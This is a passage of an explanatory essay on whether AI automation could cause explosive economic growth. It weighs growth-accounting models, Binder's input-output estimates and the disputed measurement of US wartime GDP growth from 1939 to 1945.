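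All these arguments treat AI as a tool that takes over some tasks while people do the rest. In Acemoglu's formula, this assumption caps growth whatever estimates are used. If AI did every labour task at no cost, the formula would give a one-time gain equal to the labour share, 50 to 60%, or 4 to 5% a year over ten years. The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which is only meant for small changes, so this cap is not a forecast. But it means Acemoglu's method could not have predicted explosive growth even if it were coming.

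The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the formula leaves out important effects, above all the use of AI in research. If AI speeds up invention, it creates new tasks and better machines as well as making today's tasks cheaper, and productivity growth could double even with fairly mild changes to how scientists work. Besiroglu went further, arguing that an AI able to do whatever a person can do would fit into existing jobs, and that firms could get more of it by buying more computing power. Earlier machines automated only small pieces of production, and engineers took decades to rearrange everything else around them. Even if AI couldn't do a quarter of tasks, he thought, output could rise ten- to a hundredfold. Electricity and computers could never do everything a person can, so their record can't rule out such a rise.

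*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, estimates AI's effect on growth by adding up its effects on individual tasks, and the results vary widely between scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to American growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. Charles Jones, a co-author, expects a modest effect on growth for a decade or two, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), although he thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

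Acemoglu accepts the condition too. He told Lichtenberg that huge gains would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do), but he doubts that AGI will arrive soon.

Even people who expect rapid progress in AI can hold the modest view of growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its abilities has already begun, yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Growth that fast would require several conditions to hold at once, including that automation spreads quickly through the whole economy, that people keep spending on the automated goods instead of shifting to things machines can't make, and that firms expect enough customers to justify the investment. Their own baseline of 4 to 5% would roughly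 double the economy in 15 years and is well above anything electricity or computers achieved. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

### Productivity figures for 2025 and 2026

American output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5% in the 2010s, according to Syverson. He doubts that AI started the pickup, because it began when AI investment was still small and Americans were changing jobs and founding firms unusually often. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve agree that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, although they expect large effects later.

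Industry figures are ambiguous about whether AI explains the pickup in productivity. Syverson found that productivity picked up more in industries that used more AI, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The link was more than twice as strong when he left out retail, where productivity jumped despite little use of AI, though he admitted that dropping an inconvenient industry is risky. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of the gains and that AI adoption explains little of the shift. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, found that productivity trends had changed little over time in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI.

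Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist and one of Syverson's co-authors on the J-curve, is more optimistic. He estimated that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and argued that the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it (Fortune, 2026). His estimate covers only one year and depends heavily on a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

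These figures could refute Acemoglu's forecast but can hardly confirm it, because the effect he predicts is so small. The pickup is about 0.7 percentage points a year, and his formula implies that AI adds about 0.07. If AI explains much more than a tenth of the pickup, its effect already exceeds his estimate. Predictions of explosive growth are harder to test with these figures, because someone who expects it only once machines can do nearly everything would also predict unremarkable figures for 2026.

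Firms are still using AI lightly. Between November 2025 and January 2026, central banks and a university surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and 69% of firms reported using AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Firms have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electricity, but the executives who used it averaged only about an hour and a half a week, according to notes from a Princeton (2026) seminar with Nick Bloom, one of the economists behind the survey. They reported little effect on productivity over the previous three years and expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three. Doubling the recent American rate would bring it above 4% a year, compared with an average of nearly 3% during the computer boom.

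## The view that automated labour has no precedent in any growth spurt

Many forecasters who expect explosive growth put little weight on either the growth spurts or the record of earlier technologies. In all those cases, people did much of the work, and nobody could quickly produce more people. A Korean manufacturer in the 1970s could spend its profits on more machines, but it had to find workers to run them in a population growing by 1 or 2% a year. Under full automation, a firm could also buy machines to do the workers' jobs. No country has grown under those conditions, so on this view the fastest growth of the past is a poor guide to the fastest growth possible.

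Davidson built his 2021 study around this argument, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the case for and against it in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supported both studies. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one of its researchers, Damon Binder, has since used industrial statistics to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. The three studies share much of their reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

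### When output can buy labour

Growth accounting shows why buying labour would matter so much. Take a capital share of 0.3 and a labour share of 0.7, and suppose that TFP and the workforce each grow 1% a year. Firms buy their machines out of what the economy produces, so in the long run capital grows at about the same rate as output. If that rate is *g*, then

*g* = 1% + 0.3*g* + 0.7 × 1%

and *g* comes to about 2.4%. A country that starts investing much more can grow faster for a while, because its capital then outpaces its output. But each new machine adds less when there are no extra workers to run it, and growth falls back towards 2.4%.

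Now let machines do all the work. Labour also comes out of output, so it grows at *g* as well:

*g* = TFP growth + 0.3*g* + 0.7*g*

The shares add up to 1, so *g* cancels and the equation holds only if TFP growth is zero. In that case the equation doesn't determine *g*, which depends on how much people reinvest and how much each reinvested dollar produces. If a dollar's worth of machines, including robots, produces 50 cents of output a year and people reinvest 40% of that, the stock of machines grows 20% a year, less wear and tear. If TFP does grow, each dollar of machines produces slightly more every year, so growth keeps speeding up, but slowly. With TFP growing at 1% a year, the 20% becomes about 22% after ten years. Most of the jump from 2.4% comes from being able to add labour by buying machines.

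Growth would accelerate more sharply if machines also did the research. Any number of people can use an idea at once, as with the chain rule or Python, two examples from the debate between Clancy and Besiroglu. An economy that doubles its machines and workers doubles its output, and more than doubles it if its ideas also improve.

Erdil and Besiroglu accounted for ideas getting harder to find. Based on American estimates, they assumed that 1% more research effort eventually raises TFP by only about 0.32%. If machines do the research, effort can grow as fast as output, and TFP growth becomes 0.32*g*, where *g* is output growth. Let β be the percentage rise in output from 1% more of every machine. Growth then accelerates whenever β + 0.32 is greater than 1. Building a second copy of every factory should nearly double output, which puts β close to 1 and easily meets the condition. When output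 can buy capital but not labour, β is only about 0.3, the sum is 0.62 and the feedback dies away.

They also worked out a case with no technical progress, where growth depends on the fraction of output that people save, *s*, and on the cost of a machine that does one person's work. Output grows by more than 30% a year if that cost is below $150,000 × *s*^(10/7). They put the cost at about $15,000, based on chip prices and a best guess at how much computing the human brain does. A saving rate of 20%, ordinary for a Western country, would then be enough.

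That estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. It leaves out robot bodies. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, which is within the range of expert guesses, the same saving rate gives growth of only about 6%. Allowing for machines that wear out quickly raises the necessary saving rate to about 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. Erdil and Besiroglu expected cheaper chips to make up the difference, since the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years.

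The economist Robin Hanson had reached a similar result in 2001. In his model, output grows 4.3% a year until machines take over most jobs, and then grows at roughly the rate computing capacity improves, which he put at 40% a year.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, objects that both studies rely on the AK model, in which output is proportional to capital and extra capital never becomes less useful. That assumption is open to question because it follows from full automation only if people can copy everything that production needs, and they can't copy land. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the limit is far off. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. That leaves room for output to grow perhaps a hundredfold,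 which would take 17 years at 30% a year.

### The long acceleration

Extra output could not be used to produce more workers in any growth spurt, but it did produce them, slowly, for most of human history. More output meant more food, and more food meant more surviving children, who grew up to work and sometimes to invent things. Davidson thinks this loop explains why world growth sped up over thousands of years. In the data he used, annual growth rose from 0.03% to 3% between about 5000 BCE and shortly after 1900. The loop could never run very fast, because children take many years to grow up and populations seldom grow by more than about 3% a year, whereas a factory can build a robot in weeks.

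The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for this account by comparing five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Their technology levels in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE, as one would expect if more people have more ideas. The two rankings would match by chance one time in 120. But the match may have other causes, such as Eurasia having better plants and animals to domesticate.

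One objection is that growth at the technological frontier hasn't accelerated for more than a century. Davidson answers that the loop broke around 1880, when families in rich countries began to have fewer children as they got richer. From then on, extra output raised living standards without increasing the population, and growth per person settled at about 2% a year. Another possible explanation for the steady growth is that ideas became much harder to find around the same time, but Davidson concluded that the fall in births would have ended the acceleration by itself.

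His colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to world output since 10,000 BCE and projected it forward. The median projection has the first year of explosive growth in 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Davidson doesn't trust the curve as a forecast, because it assumes that extra output still turns into extra people and it overestimates growth since 1960. He would trust it again only if AI could replace workers. The curve also fits the Industrial Revolution badly, since growth then rose faster than the model predicted. Most research on very long-run growth treats that period as a one-off change instead of part of a smooth acceleration, and the ancient data are too poor to settle the matter.

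The long series therefore makes another acceleration more plausible, but the case still depends on AI restoring the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu used the series to estimate odds. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the first farmers, and one new obstacle, the fall in births, appeared in that time. A standard rule for estimating from so few cases gives a 40% chance that another obstacle appears before growth rises another tenfold. After examining the likely obstacles, they thought 40% was too high, and they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson was more cautious in 2021, giving at least a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and at least a one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did, which together make a little over 10%.

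Economists who make long-run forecasts have given much lower odds. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth per person would average below 5% up to 2100. But the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and didn't mention AI.

### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) traces his method to Wassily Leontief, an economist who began recording what each industry buys from every other in the 1930s. In 1945 Leontief used these input-output tables to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for another war.

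Binder used the American input-output tables for 2017, which show, for example, how many dollars of steel go into a dollar of cars. He added figures for each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. Then he asked how fast this economy could grow if machines did all the work, production methods stayed the same and people reinvested everything.

A made-up economy with one product shows how the calculation works. The product also serves as the economy's machinery. Making a dollar's worth uses up 50 cents' worth of it, replacing worn-out machines takes another 5 cents, and each dollar of yearly output requires 75 cents of machines. That leaves 45 cents for new machines, so the economy can grow at 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6 a year. For the real economy, *The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same with 398 industries:

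*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry, *A* the materials and services each one uses up, *D* the replacement of worn-out capital and *B* the capital each one needs per dollar of output. Binder looked for the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together at the highest rate *g*, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate. The fastest-growing mix is very different from today's economy. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, while robots make up only 1.4%.

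To price the labour, Binder assumed a $30,000 robot body that does the physical work of about four people, and a $425,000 server, with its share of a data centre, for every 130 workers. With plants running as they do now, output then grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.56 a year, which means it rises 75% in a year and doubles in about 1.2 years. The Census Bureau asks American manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, with plants running day and night as in a wartime mobilisation and stopping only for maintenance. Using their answers raises the rate to 0.79, and output doubles in less than 11 months.

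Both figures ignore some large costs, which Binder then added. In the table, each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Cost added | Rate, plants used as now | Doubling time | Rate, emergency use | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
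| Construction lags | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Construction lags matter because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows. Binder assumed average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. He modelled consumption with a standard formula that weighs spending now against being richer later, and this cut growth roughly in half. He thinks competition would push people to reinvest more than the formula implies. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would have about twice its output after two years.

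With everything included, output in Binder's model grows about 26% a year if plants are used as they are now and 38% in emergency use. Only the second rate passes the 30% threshold for explosive growth, so even in this model, whether growth is explosive depends on how intensively plants are used and how much people consume.

The energy figures also look optimistic. The world has already used about half its recoverable oil, and building a second copy of today's capital stock would take most of the rest. *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubles mining and fuel costs to approximate a switch to other energy, and this lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.70 in emergency use. But its separate estimate for an economy running on solar power and four-hour batteries, at the costs expected in 2030, is 0.45. If lags and consumption reduced that rate in proportion, growth would be about 23% a year. One reader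 pointed out that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed.

He also considers his estimates conservative because engineers designed the methods of 2017 around expensive human workers and because he allowed for no new technology. Someone who expects AI to speed up invention would raise the estimate in every row of the table considerably.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the growth spurts, because Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. The Baumol effect would shrink the factories' weight in GDP as their goods got cheaper. If those goods fell to a tenth of spending, factories that doubled their output every year would add only about 10 percentage points to GDP growth. So even if Binder is right about factories, official statistics might never show GDP growth of 30%.

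### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that has already shifted towards machinery and construction. Today's economy makes many restaurant meals and few machine tools, so it would have to make that shift first. Binder modelled the shift with 71 industries and an imaginary planner who directs investment as well as possible while keeping everyone's consumption at or above its present level. He measured progress by energy output, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to expand.

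With machines running day and night, the first doubling of energy output takes roughly four to five years. It takes 4.3 years if people reinvest half of all output and new capacity takes six months to come into use, and 5.3 years if they reinvest 30%. Reinvesting more than about 70% barely shortens this, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, so they would have to save more even to reinvest 30%. Reinvesting 50% would exceed the high East Asian rates that Erdil and Besiroglu cite.

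A first doubling in 4.3 to 5.3 years means growth of 14 to 18% a year, about the pace of total output in America's best war years. If people reinvest half, the second doubling takes only another 2.3 years, which means growth of about 35% a year. So once machines can do all the work, Binder's model first produces several years of growth at a rate that a country has reached before, and explosive growth comes later. Unlike wartime growth, though, this growth starts from a rich economy at normal employment and then speeds up.

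Davidson and Rose Hadshar had estimated a similar speed for robots, with a much simpler calculation, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half of its physical capital, so at that rate factories could make a second set of factories in two years. Running them at all hours under better management by AI would cut this to a year or less. Binder was one of two people who suggested the approach to them, which partly explains why the estimates are similar.

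They also asked how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that works day and night at the pace of a very good worker does about $240,000 of work a year, so it would earn back its cost in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that makes it, and doubling the number of robots every few months would mean building new factories in weeks. Including those costs raised the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI engineers and managers lowered it to about one year. They trusted this method less, and concluded that doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades".

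Forethought expects a stage before the robots in which AI directs human workers through phones and cameras. It guesses that this would raise physical output about tenfold, mostly by bringing average workers and firms up to the level of the best. This stage resembles the spurts more than anything in Binder's model does, since people would still do the work and the gain would come from spreading known methods.

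### Tasks that stay human

Clancy's argument about bottlenecks applies here too. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to it. Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links".

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, first applied this idea to the past. They found that machines have improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than everything else that raises productivity, including workers. Most of the benefit of automation came from handing tasks to machines that keep improving. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, there would have been almost no TFP growth from then to 2023, because the tasks left to people would have held back the rest.

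They then projected the same process forward, with automation also speeding up research. In this projection, growth accelerates for at least 75 years and rises to 5% a year or more. But the early effect is small, with output only 4% above the old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060.

Jones and Tonetti simulated three futures. In one, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite in finite time. In another, people keep a few tasks for ever and growth ends up at the slow rate at which people improve. The third falls in between. The three look nearly the same for the next 75 years, so their slow start comes from how quickly tasks pass from people to machines. They set that pace from the historical record, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks each industry had automated. They describe this estimate as the weakest part of their results so far.

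Binder accepts that there are weak links but disputes their size. He points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from all the other tasks could move over to help, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. An economy that doubled every year would reach that point in a little over four years, and he expects the last tasks to have been automated by then. His model also doesn't require full automation, only machines that can do construction, machining and assembly. He argues that the work of doctors, lawyers and babysitters has no effect on how fast the factories multiply.

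Erdil and Besiroglu put the same idea into a formula. If people keep a fraction *f* of tasks and machines can do unlimited amounts of the rest, output rises by a factor of *f*^((1−ρ)/ρ). Here ρ is a negative number, and the further it is below zero, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. With *f* at a tenth and ρ at −1, output rises 100-fold. With *f* at a quarter and ρ at −2, it rises only eightfold, which is growth of 30% a year if spread over eight years but 11% if spread over 20. They admit that assuming unlimited machine labour overstates the result, since all the computers in the world in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers. The formula also assumes that people can move freely to the remaining tasks, but retraining a lorry driver as an electrician takes time.

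Epoch AI has a model that includes this friction. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth in the model could pass 20% a year once AI could do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it could do 50 to 70%. They then assumed that displaced workers never change tasks, that investors are unsure how far automation will go and that AI companies keep only part of the value they create. Growth was still 12% with 40% of tasks automated, about the peak rates of the East Asian economies. But the standard version of the model also predicts 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. A model whose early predictions are this far off may be missing obstacles that would also matter later.

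Computer chips could be one such obstacle. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected advanced chips to be the hardest part of the economy to double every year, because chip-making is complex and new plants take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs. The reader thought the share mattered less than whether money could speed up the work, and Binder said he hadn't looked into that in detail.

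### What people would choose to build

The input-output tables show what factories could do but not what people would want them to do. Someone who reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Binder, Moorhouse 2026), on an online forum commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

Another reader of Binder's series questioned whether there would be enough demand, asking who would be buying a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand could support at least three doublings. After that, the case for further growth depends on other motives, such as an arms race, which are much harder to predict.

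Governments might also ban automated labour. Binder argues that a ban would fail because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and any country that allowed one would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours. Erdil and Besiroglu think rules on AI would work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad from the 1780s, and the government gave up in the 1840s. But England was trying to keep a profitable technology from rivals who wanted it, whereas governments that all feared the same technology would have more reason to cooperate.

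## How fast the US economy really grew during the war

In Binder's model, a fully automated economy starts out growing by 14 to 18% a year, about as fast as the United States grew in its best war years. Those years are the main evidence that a rich country has ever grown that fast, so the accuracy of the figures matters. The table gives the official growth rates, from DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*, and the level of output, calculated from FRED's figures.

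| Year | Growth of real GDP | Output, 1939 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 8.0% | 100.0 |
| 1940 | 8.8% | 108.8 |
| 1941 | 17.7% | 128.1 |
| 1942 | 18.9% | 152.3 |
| 1943 | 17.0% | 178.2 |
| 1944 | 7.9% | 192.4 |
| 1945 | −1.0% | 190.5 |
| 1946 | −11.6% | 168.4 |
| 1947 | −1.1% | 166.5 |

Output fell 11.6% in 1946, more than in any other year of the series except 1932, yet people hardly noticed a slump. Unemployment was 2.6% in the 1946 fiscal year and 3.8% in the next, according to figures used in Robert Higgs's *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992), and consumers bought 10 to 12% more in 1946 than in 1945. Output fell because the government had stopped buying weapons. The size of both the wartime boom and the slump therefore depends on how statisticians valued those weapons.

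### The price of a tank

Statisticians need prices to add up an economy's output, because prices tell them how many loaves of bread to count as equal to one car. In an ordinary market, prices roughly reflect both what buyers will pay and what the goods cost to make. But a tank has only one buyer, the government, which agrees a price with the manufacturer by contract, and statisticians count whatever it paid. In The Daily Economy's *Making GDP Great Again*, the economists Vincent Geloso and Chandler Reilly point out that, by this method, a government could raise GDP by hiring a million people to dig holes and fill them in again.

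Comparing weapons from different years is even harder. To measure real growth from 1939 to 1943, statisticians have to value 1943 output at 1939 prices, but many of the weapons made in 1943 didn't exist in 1939. Simon Kuznets, who had done much of the early work on measuring national income, noted in *National Product, 1939-1943* (1945) that even where both years had a "war plane", the two machines had little in common except the name. He objected that the Commerce Department, in its official figures, assumed that munitions prices hadn't changed since 1939 and were comparable with civilian prices.

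Kuznets's own method started from the labour and capital used to make war goods. Peacetime industries used these too, so they had 1939 prices. The government spent about $81 billion on war output in 1943. Pay and other costs had risen about 60% since 1939, so the same resources would have cost about $50 billion at 1939 rates. He then had to judge how efficiently war plants used those resources compared with similar peacetime industries in 1939. He had little evidence, so he tried several assumptions. The table gives the resulting estimates of gross national product (GNP), which counts the output of a country's own residents and was almost the same as GDP for the United States at the time.

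| Assumed efficiency of war plants in early 1943 | War output in 1943, billions of 1939 dollars | Rise in GNP, 1939–43 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% below peacetime industries | 44.6 | 48.6% | 10.4% |
| 5% above | 54.8 | 61.1% | 12.7% |
| 30% above | 64.8 | 73.6% | 14.8% |
| No adjustment for the level of efficiency | 75.3 | 86.1% | 16.8% |

The Commerce Department estimated at the time that the economy grew 75.3%, or 15.1% a year, and today's official series gives 15.5% a year for the same period. Kuznets preferred the lowest estimate because war plants used workers and materials lavishly, parts arrived late, and the armed forces kept changing their specifications. But he admitted the choice was "largely a matter of judgment".

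On Kuznets's preferred figure, the war boom was only a little faster than the recovery from 1933 to 1937, when GNP rose 43% in four years. He still thought the war years more impressive, because the earlier recovery started from the bottom of a depression, while output in 1939 had already passed its 1937 peak. He also noted that when women left unpaid work at home for factory jobs, every estimate of national output included their factory work but made no deduction for the housework they no longer had time to do.

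### Prewar or postwar prices

Even if every weapon had a known price, the growth rate would depend on which year's prices the statistician used. Suppose an economy makes only cars and guns. Before the war it makes 100 cars and 10 guns a year, and four years later it makes 40 cars and 120 guns. A car costs $1,000 throughout. A gun costs $2,000 before the war, when workshops make a few at a time, and $1,000 four years later, because factories have learned to make them in bulk.

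| Prices used | Output before the war | Output four years later | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prewar | $120,000 | $280,000 | 133% | 23.6% |
| Postwar | $110,000 | $160,000 | 45% | 9.8% |

The quantities are the same in both rows. Prewar prices give faster growth because they put the most weight on guns, and gun production grew the most. Both answers are valid, but one values wartime output at what things cost before the war and the other at what they cost once factories could make guns cheaply.

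When the Commerce Department introduced annual estimates of real GNP in 1951, it used the prices of a single base year, according to *National Income and Product Accounts of the United States, 1929–97*. Today's official series instead calculates growth from each year to the next twice, once at each year's prices, then takes the geometric mean of the two growth rates and links the results into a chain. Treating the four years of the example as one step, this method gives growth of 84%, or 16.5% a year.

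The base year also makes a large difference to the real figures. A table in Higgs shows that output rose 72.5% from 1939 to 1944 in an edition of the official series that used 1958 prices, and 92.7% in one that used 1982 prices. These rises average 11.5% and 14.0% a year. Here the later prices gave faster growth, the reverse of the example. One likely reason is that pay had risen faster than the prices of goods, so 1982 prices put a higher value on the work of millions of soldiers. The chained series also gives 14.0%. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, notes that chaining raises measured growth both from 1929 to 1941 and from 1941 to 1948.

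The same problem would arise in Binder's automated economy if machines became cheaper as they multiplied, so a forecast of 30% growth could prove right or wrong depending on the prices used to measure growth.

### Inflation under price controls

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so if the index is too low, real output looks too high. During the war the government fixed most prices and rationed many goods, which kept the official index down. But the index missed black-market prices and the hours people spent queuing or arranging illegal swaps of ration coupons. It also missed hidden price increases. Some manufacturers let quality slip, while others added useless trimmings so that they could sell the product in a higher price bracket. Landlords who couldn't raise the rent stopped doing repairs.

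Many goods disappeared from ordinary sale. Field (2017), in *Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, describes how the government stopped passenger car production in February 1942, leaving dealers with 520,000 unsold cars that people could buy only with a special permit. Production didn't resume until October 1945. Factories also stopped making refrigerators, washing machines and vacuum cleaners. A price index can capture a rise in the price of cars, but it can't capture a ban on making them, because cars that aren't made have no price to record.

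Economists have since tried to estimate how far the official index understated prices. The estimates Higgs collected for 1944 range from 4.9% (Geofrey Mills and Hugh Rockoff) to 13.4% (Kuznets). Higgs thought the lowest too small to be credible and put most trust in Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's 7.7%. If today's series has the same fault, their correction alone would lower average annual growth from 1939 to 1944 from 14% to about 12%.

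After the war, the official index overstated inflation instead. When controls ended in 1946, prices rose openly to levels that many shoppers had in effect already been paying, and the index counted the whole rise as new inflation. This made the fall in real output look steeper than it was, just as hidden inflation had made the wartime boom look larger.

### What civilians could buy

In the standard figures, total consumption was 4 to 5% higher in 1944 than in 1941. The population was growing by more than 1% a year, so consumption per person hardly changed. Higgs recalculated consumption per person with Friedman and Schwartz's price index. Between 1939 and 1944, spending per person rose 53% while prices rose 50%, so real consumption per person rose only 2%. By his estimate, it fell 6% between 1941 and 1943, was still below its 1941 level in 1945, and then jumped 18% in 1946, when the economy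 was supposed to have slumped.

Harold Vatter, a historian of the war economy, objected that the civilian population shrank by nearly five million between 1941 and 1944 as men joined the forces, leaving fewer people at home to share the goods. If none of the recorded consumption went to soldiers, Higgs's figures would imply that consumption per civilian was about the same in 1944 as in 1941. Higgs accepted the point but found it unsettling, since it meant that civilians did better by sending millions of men to places where they could buy nothing. He also thought his consumption figures were still too high, because the price index he used covers weapons as well as consumer goods, and weapons prices had risen less.

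The starting year also matters, because car sales rose rapidly in 1940 and 1941, making 1941 a high point to measure from. Civilians did gain during the war compared with 1939, and Higgs agreed that they were probably better off on average than in the 1930s. But even in the estimates with the largest gains, civilian consumption rose far less than official output, which nearly doubled.

Americans also worked harder for what they got. The average week in manufacturing rose from 38.1 hours in 1940 to 45.2 in 1944, and the share of people aged 14 and over in civilian jobs rose from 47.6% to 57.9%. Disabling injuries per hour worked in manufacturing rose by more than 30% between 1940 and 1943. Still, some people gained a great deal, including many Black workers who left the rural South for factory jobs in the North and West. Many others felt richer because they were saving money they could not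 yet spend.

Higgs also cited share prices, which fell 28% between 1939 and 1942 even though company profits after tax doubled. They then rose 37% between 1944 and 1946, while profits fell. He took this to mean that investors expected real prosperity only with peace. This is weaker evidence than the consumption figures, because investors in 1942 may simply have feared that the country would lose the war.

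*A Defense-Adjusted National Accounting of the US Economy and its Implications, 1791-2023* (Geloso and Reilly, 2025) subtracts military spending from national output, corrects for price controls, and concludes that the usual figures greatly overstate wartime living standards. It builds on Higgs's approach, so its agreement with him is not independent confirmation. Output without military spending also includes private investment, which fell 64% between 1941 and 1943, so this measure can drop sharply even when consumption does not.

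### Whether to count the weapons

By 1943 about 40% of the American labour force was in the armed forces, working for them as civilians or employed in defence industries. How fast the economy grew depends heavily on how much of their work belongs in national output.

Higgs would leave all defence spending out of national output. Statisticians count a loaf of bread but not the flour that went into it, because that would count the flour twice. Higgs argued that defence is like the flour, because people don't want tanks for their own sake. Tanks protect the economy that makes the things people do want, so he saw their cost as a kind of maintenance. By this reasoning, spending more on defence in wartime doesn't make the country richer.

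Kuznets agreed about peacetime but made an exception for a war of survival, when he thought winning mattered at least as much as people's welfare. His later estimates counted less and less of the war effort. In 1952 he left out soldiers' pay and food and again valued weapons below their official prices. *Appendices and Index to "Capital in the American Economy"* (Kuznets and Jenks, 1961) uses a peacetime definition, which counts what reaches consumers and what adds to the capital stock, including durable military equipment. The table compares these estimates with today's official series and Higgs's, all with 1939 as 100.

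| Estimate | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 | 1949 | Average growth, 1939–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official GDP, today's series | 128.1 | 178.2 | 192.4 | 190.5 | 168.4 | 172.4 | 14.0% |
| Kuznets, 1952 | 121.8 | 132.5 | 135.8 | 139.4 | 151.0 | 152.6 | 6.3% |
| Kuznets, peacetime definition | 121.7 | 117.6 | 122.1 | 125.6 | 146.5 | 148.5 | 4.1% |
| Higgs, no military spending | 119.4 | 102.2 | 105.4 | 114.3 | 144.8 | 147.5 | 1.1% |

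The three lower series have no slump in 1946. Output rises that year by 8% in Kuznets's 1952 estimate and by 27% in Higgs's.

Still, there is a good case for the official approach. The Commerce Department designed GNP to show how much the country could produce and how much of that could go to the war. By its first estimate, in January 1942, the country could afford a defence budget of $56 billion, up from $1.6 billion in 1940, according to the College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three*. To make room for it, business investment would have to fall by 80%, production of durable consumer goods by 70%, and production of basic consumer goods by only 4%. Planners based arms production on this calculation, and the results roughly matched it. Investment collapsed, car production stopped, and total consumption barely changed.

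The weapons were also real output. The United States built 297,000 aircraft, 86,338 tanks and 6,500 naval ships between mid-1940 and mid-1945. Field doubts that war production did the postwar economy much good, but does not dispute that the country made an extraordinary quantity of arms in a short time. Forecasters who cite the war want to know how fast production can grow when a country puts everything into it, so they have to count the weapons, because those were what the country was trying to produce.

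Higgs rejected this defence as well. He wrote that economics "is not a science of hammers and nails", and argued that without market prices we cannot tell how many cars a tank is worth. This is a strong objection to any precise figure, but Kuznets's 1945 method partly answers it, because tanks and cars use some of the same kinds of labour and machinery, whose costs can be compared. By that method, output grew about 10% a year from 1939 to 1943 if the war plants were wasteful, and about 15% if they were considerably more efficient than peacetime industry. Kuznets returned to the official price adjustment in his 1961 work because his own was too difficult to apply over a longer period. His method is therefore a rough guide, but it suggests that the official 15.5% for those years is near the top of the plausible range.

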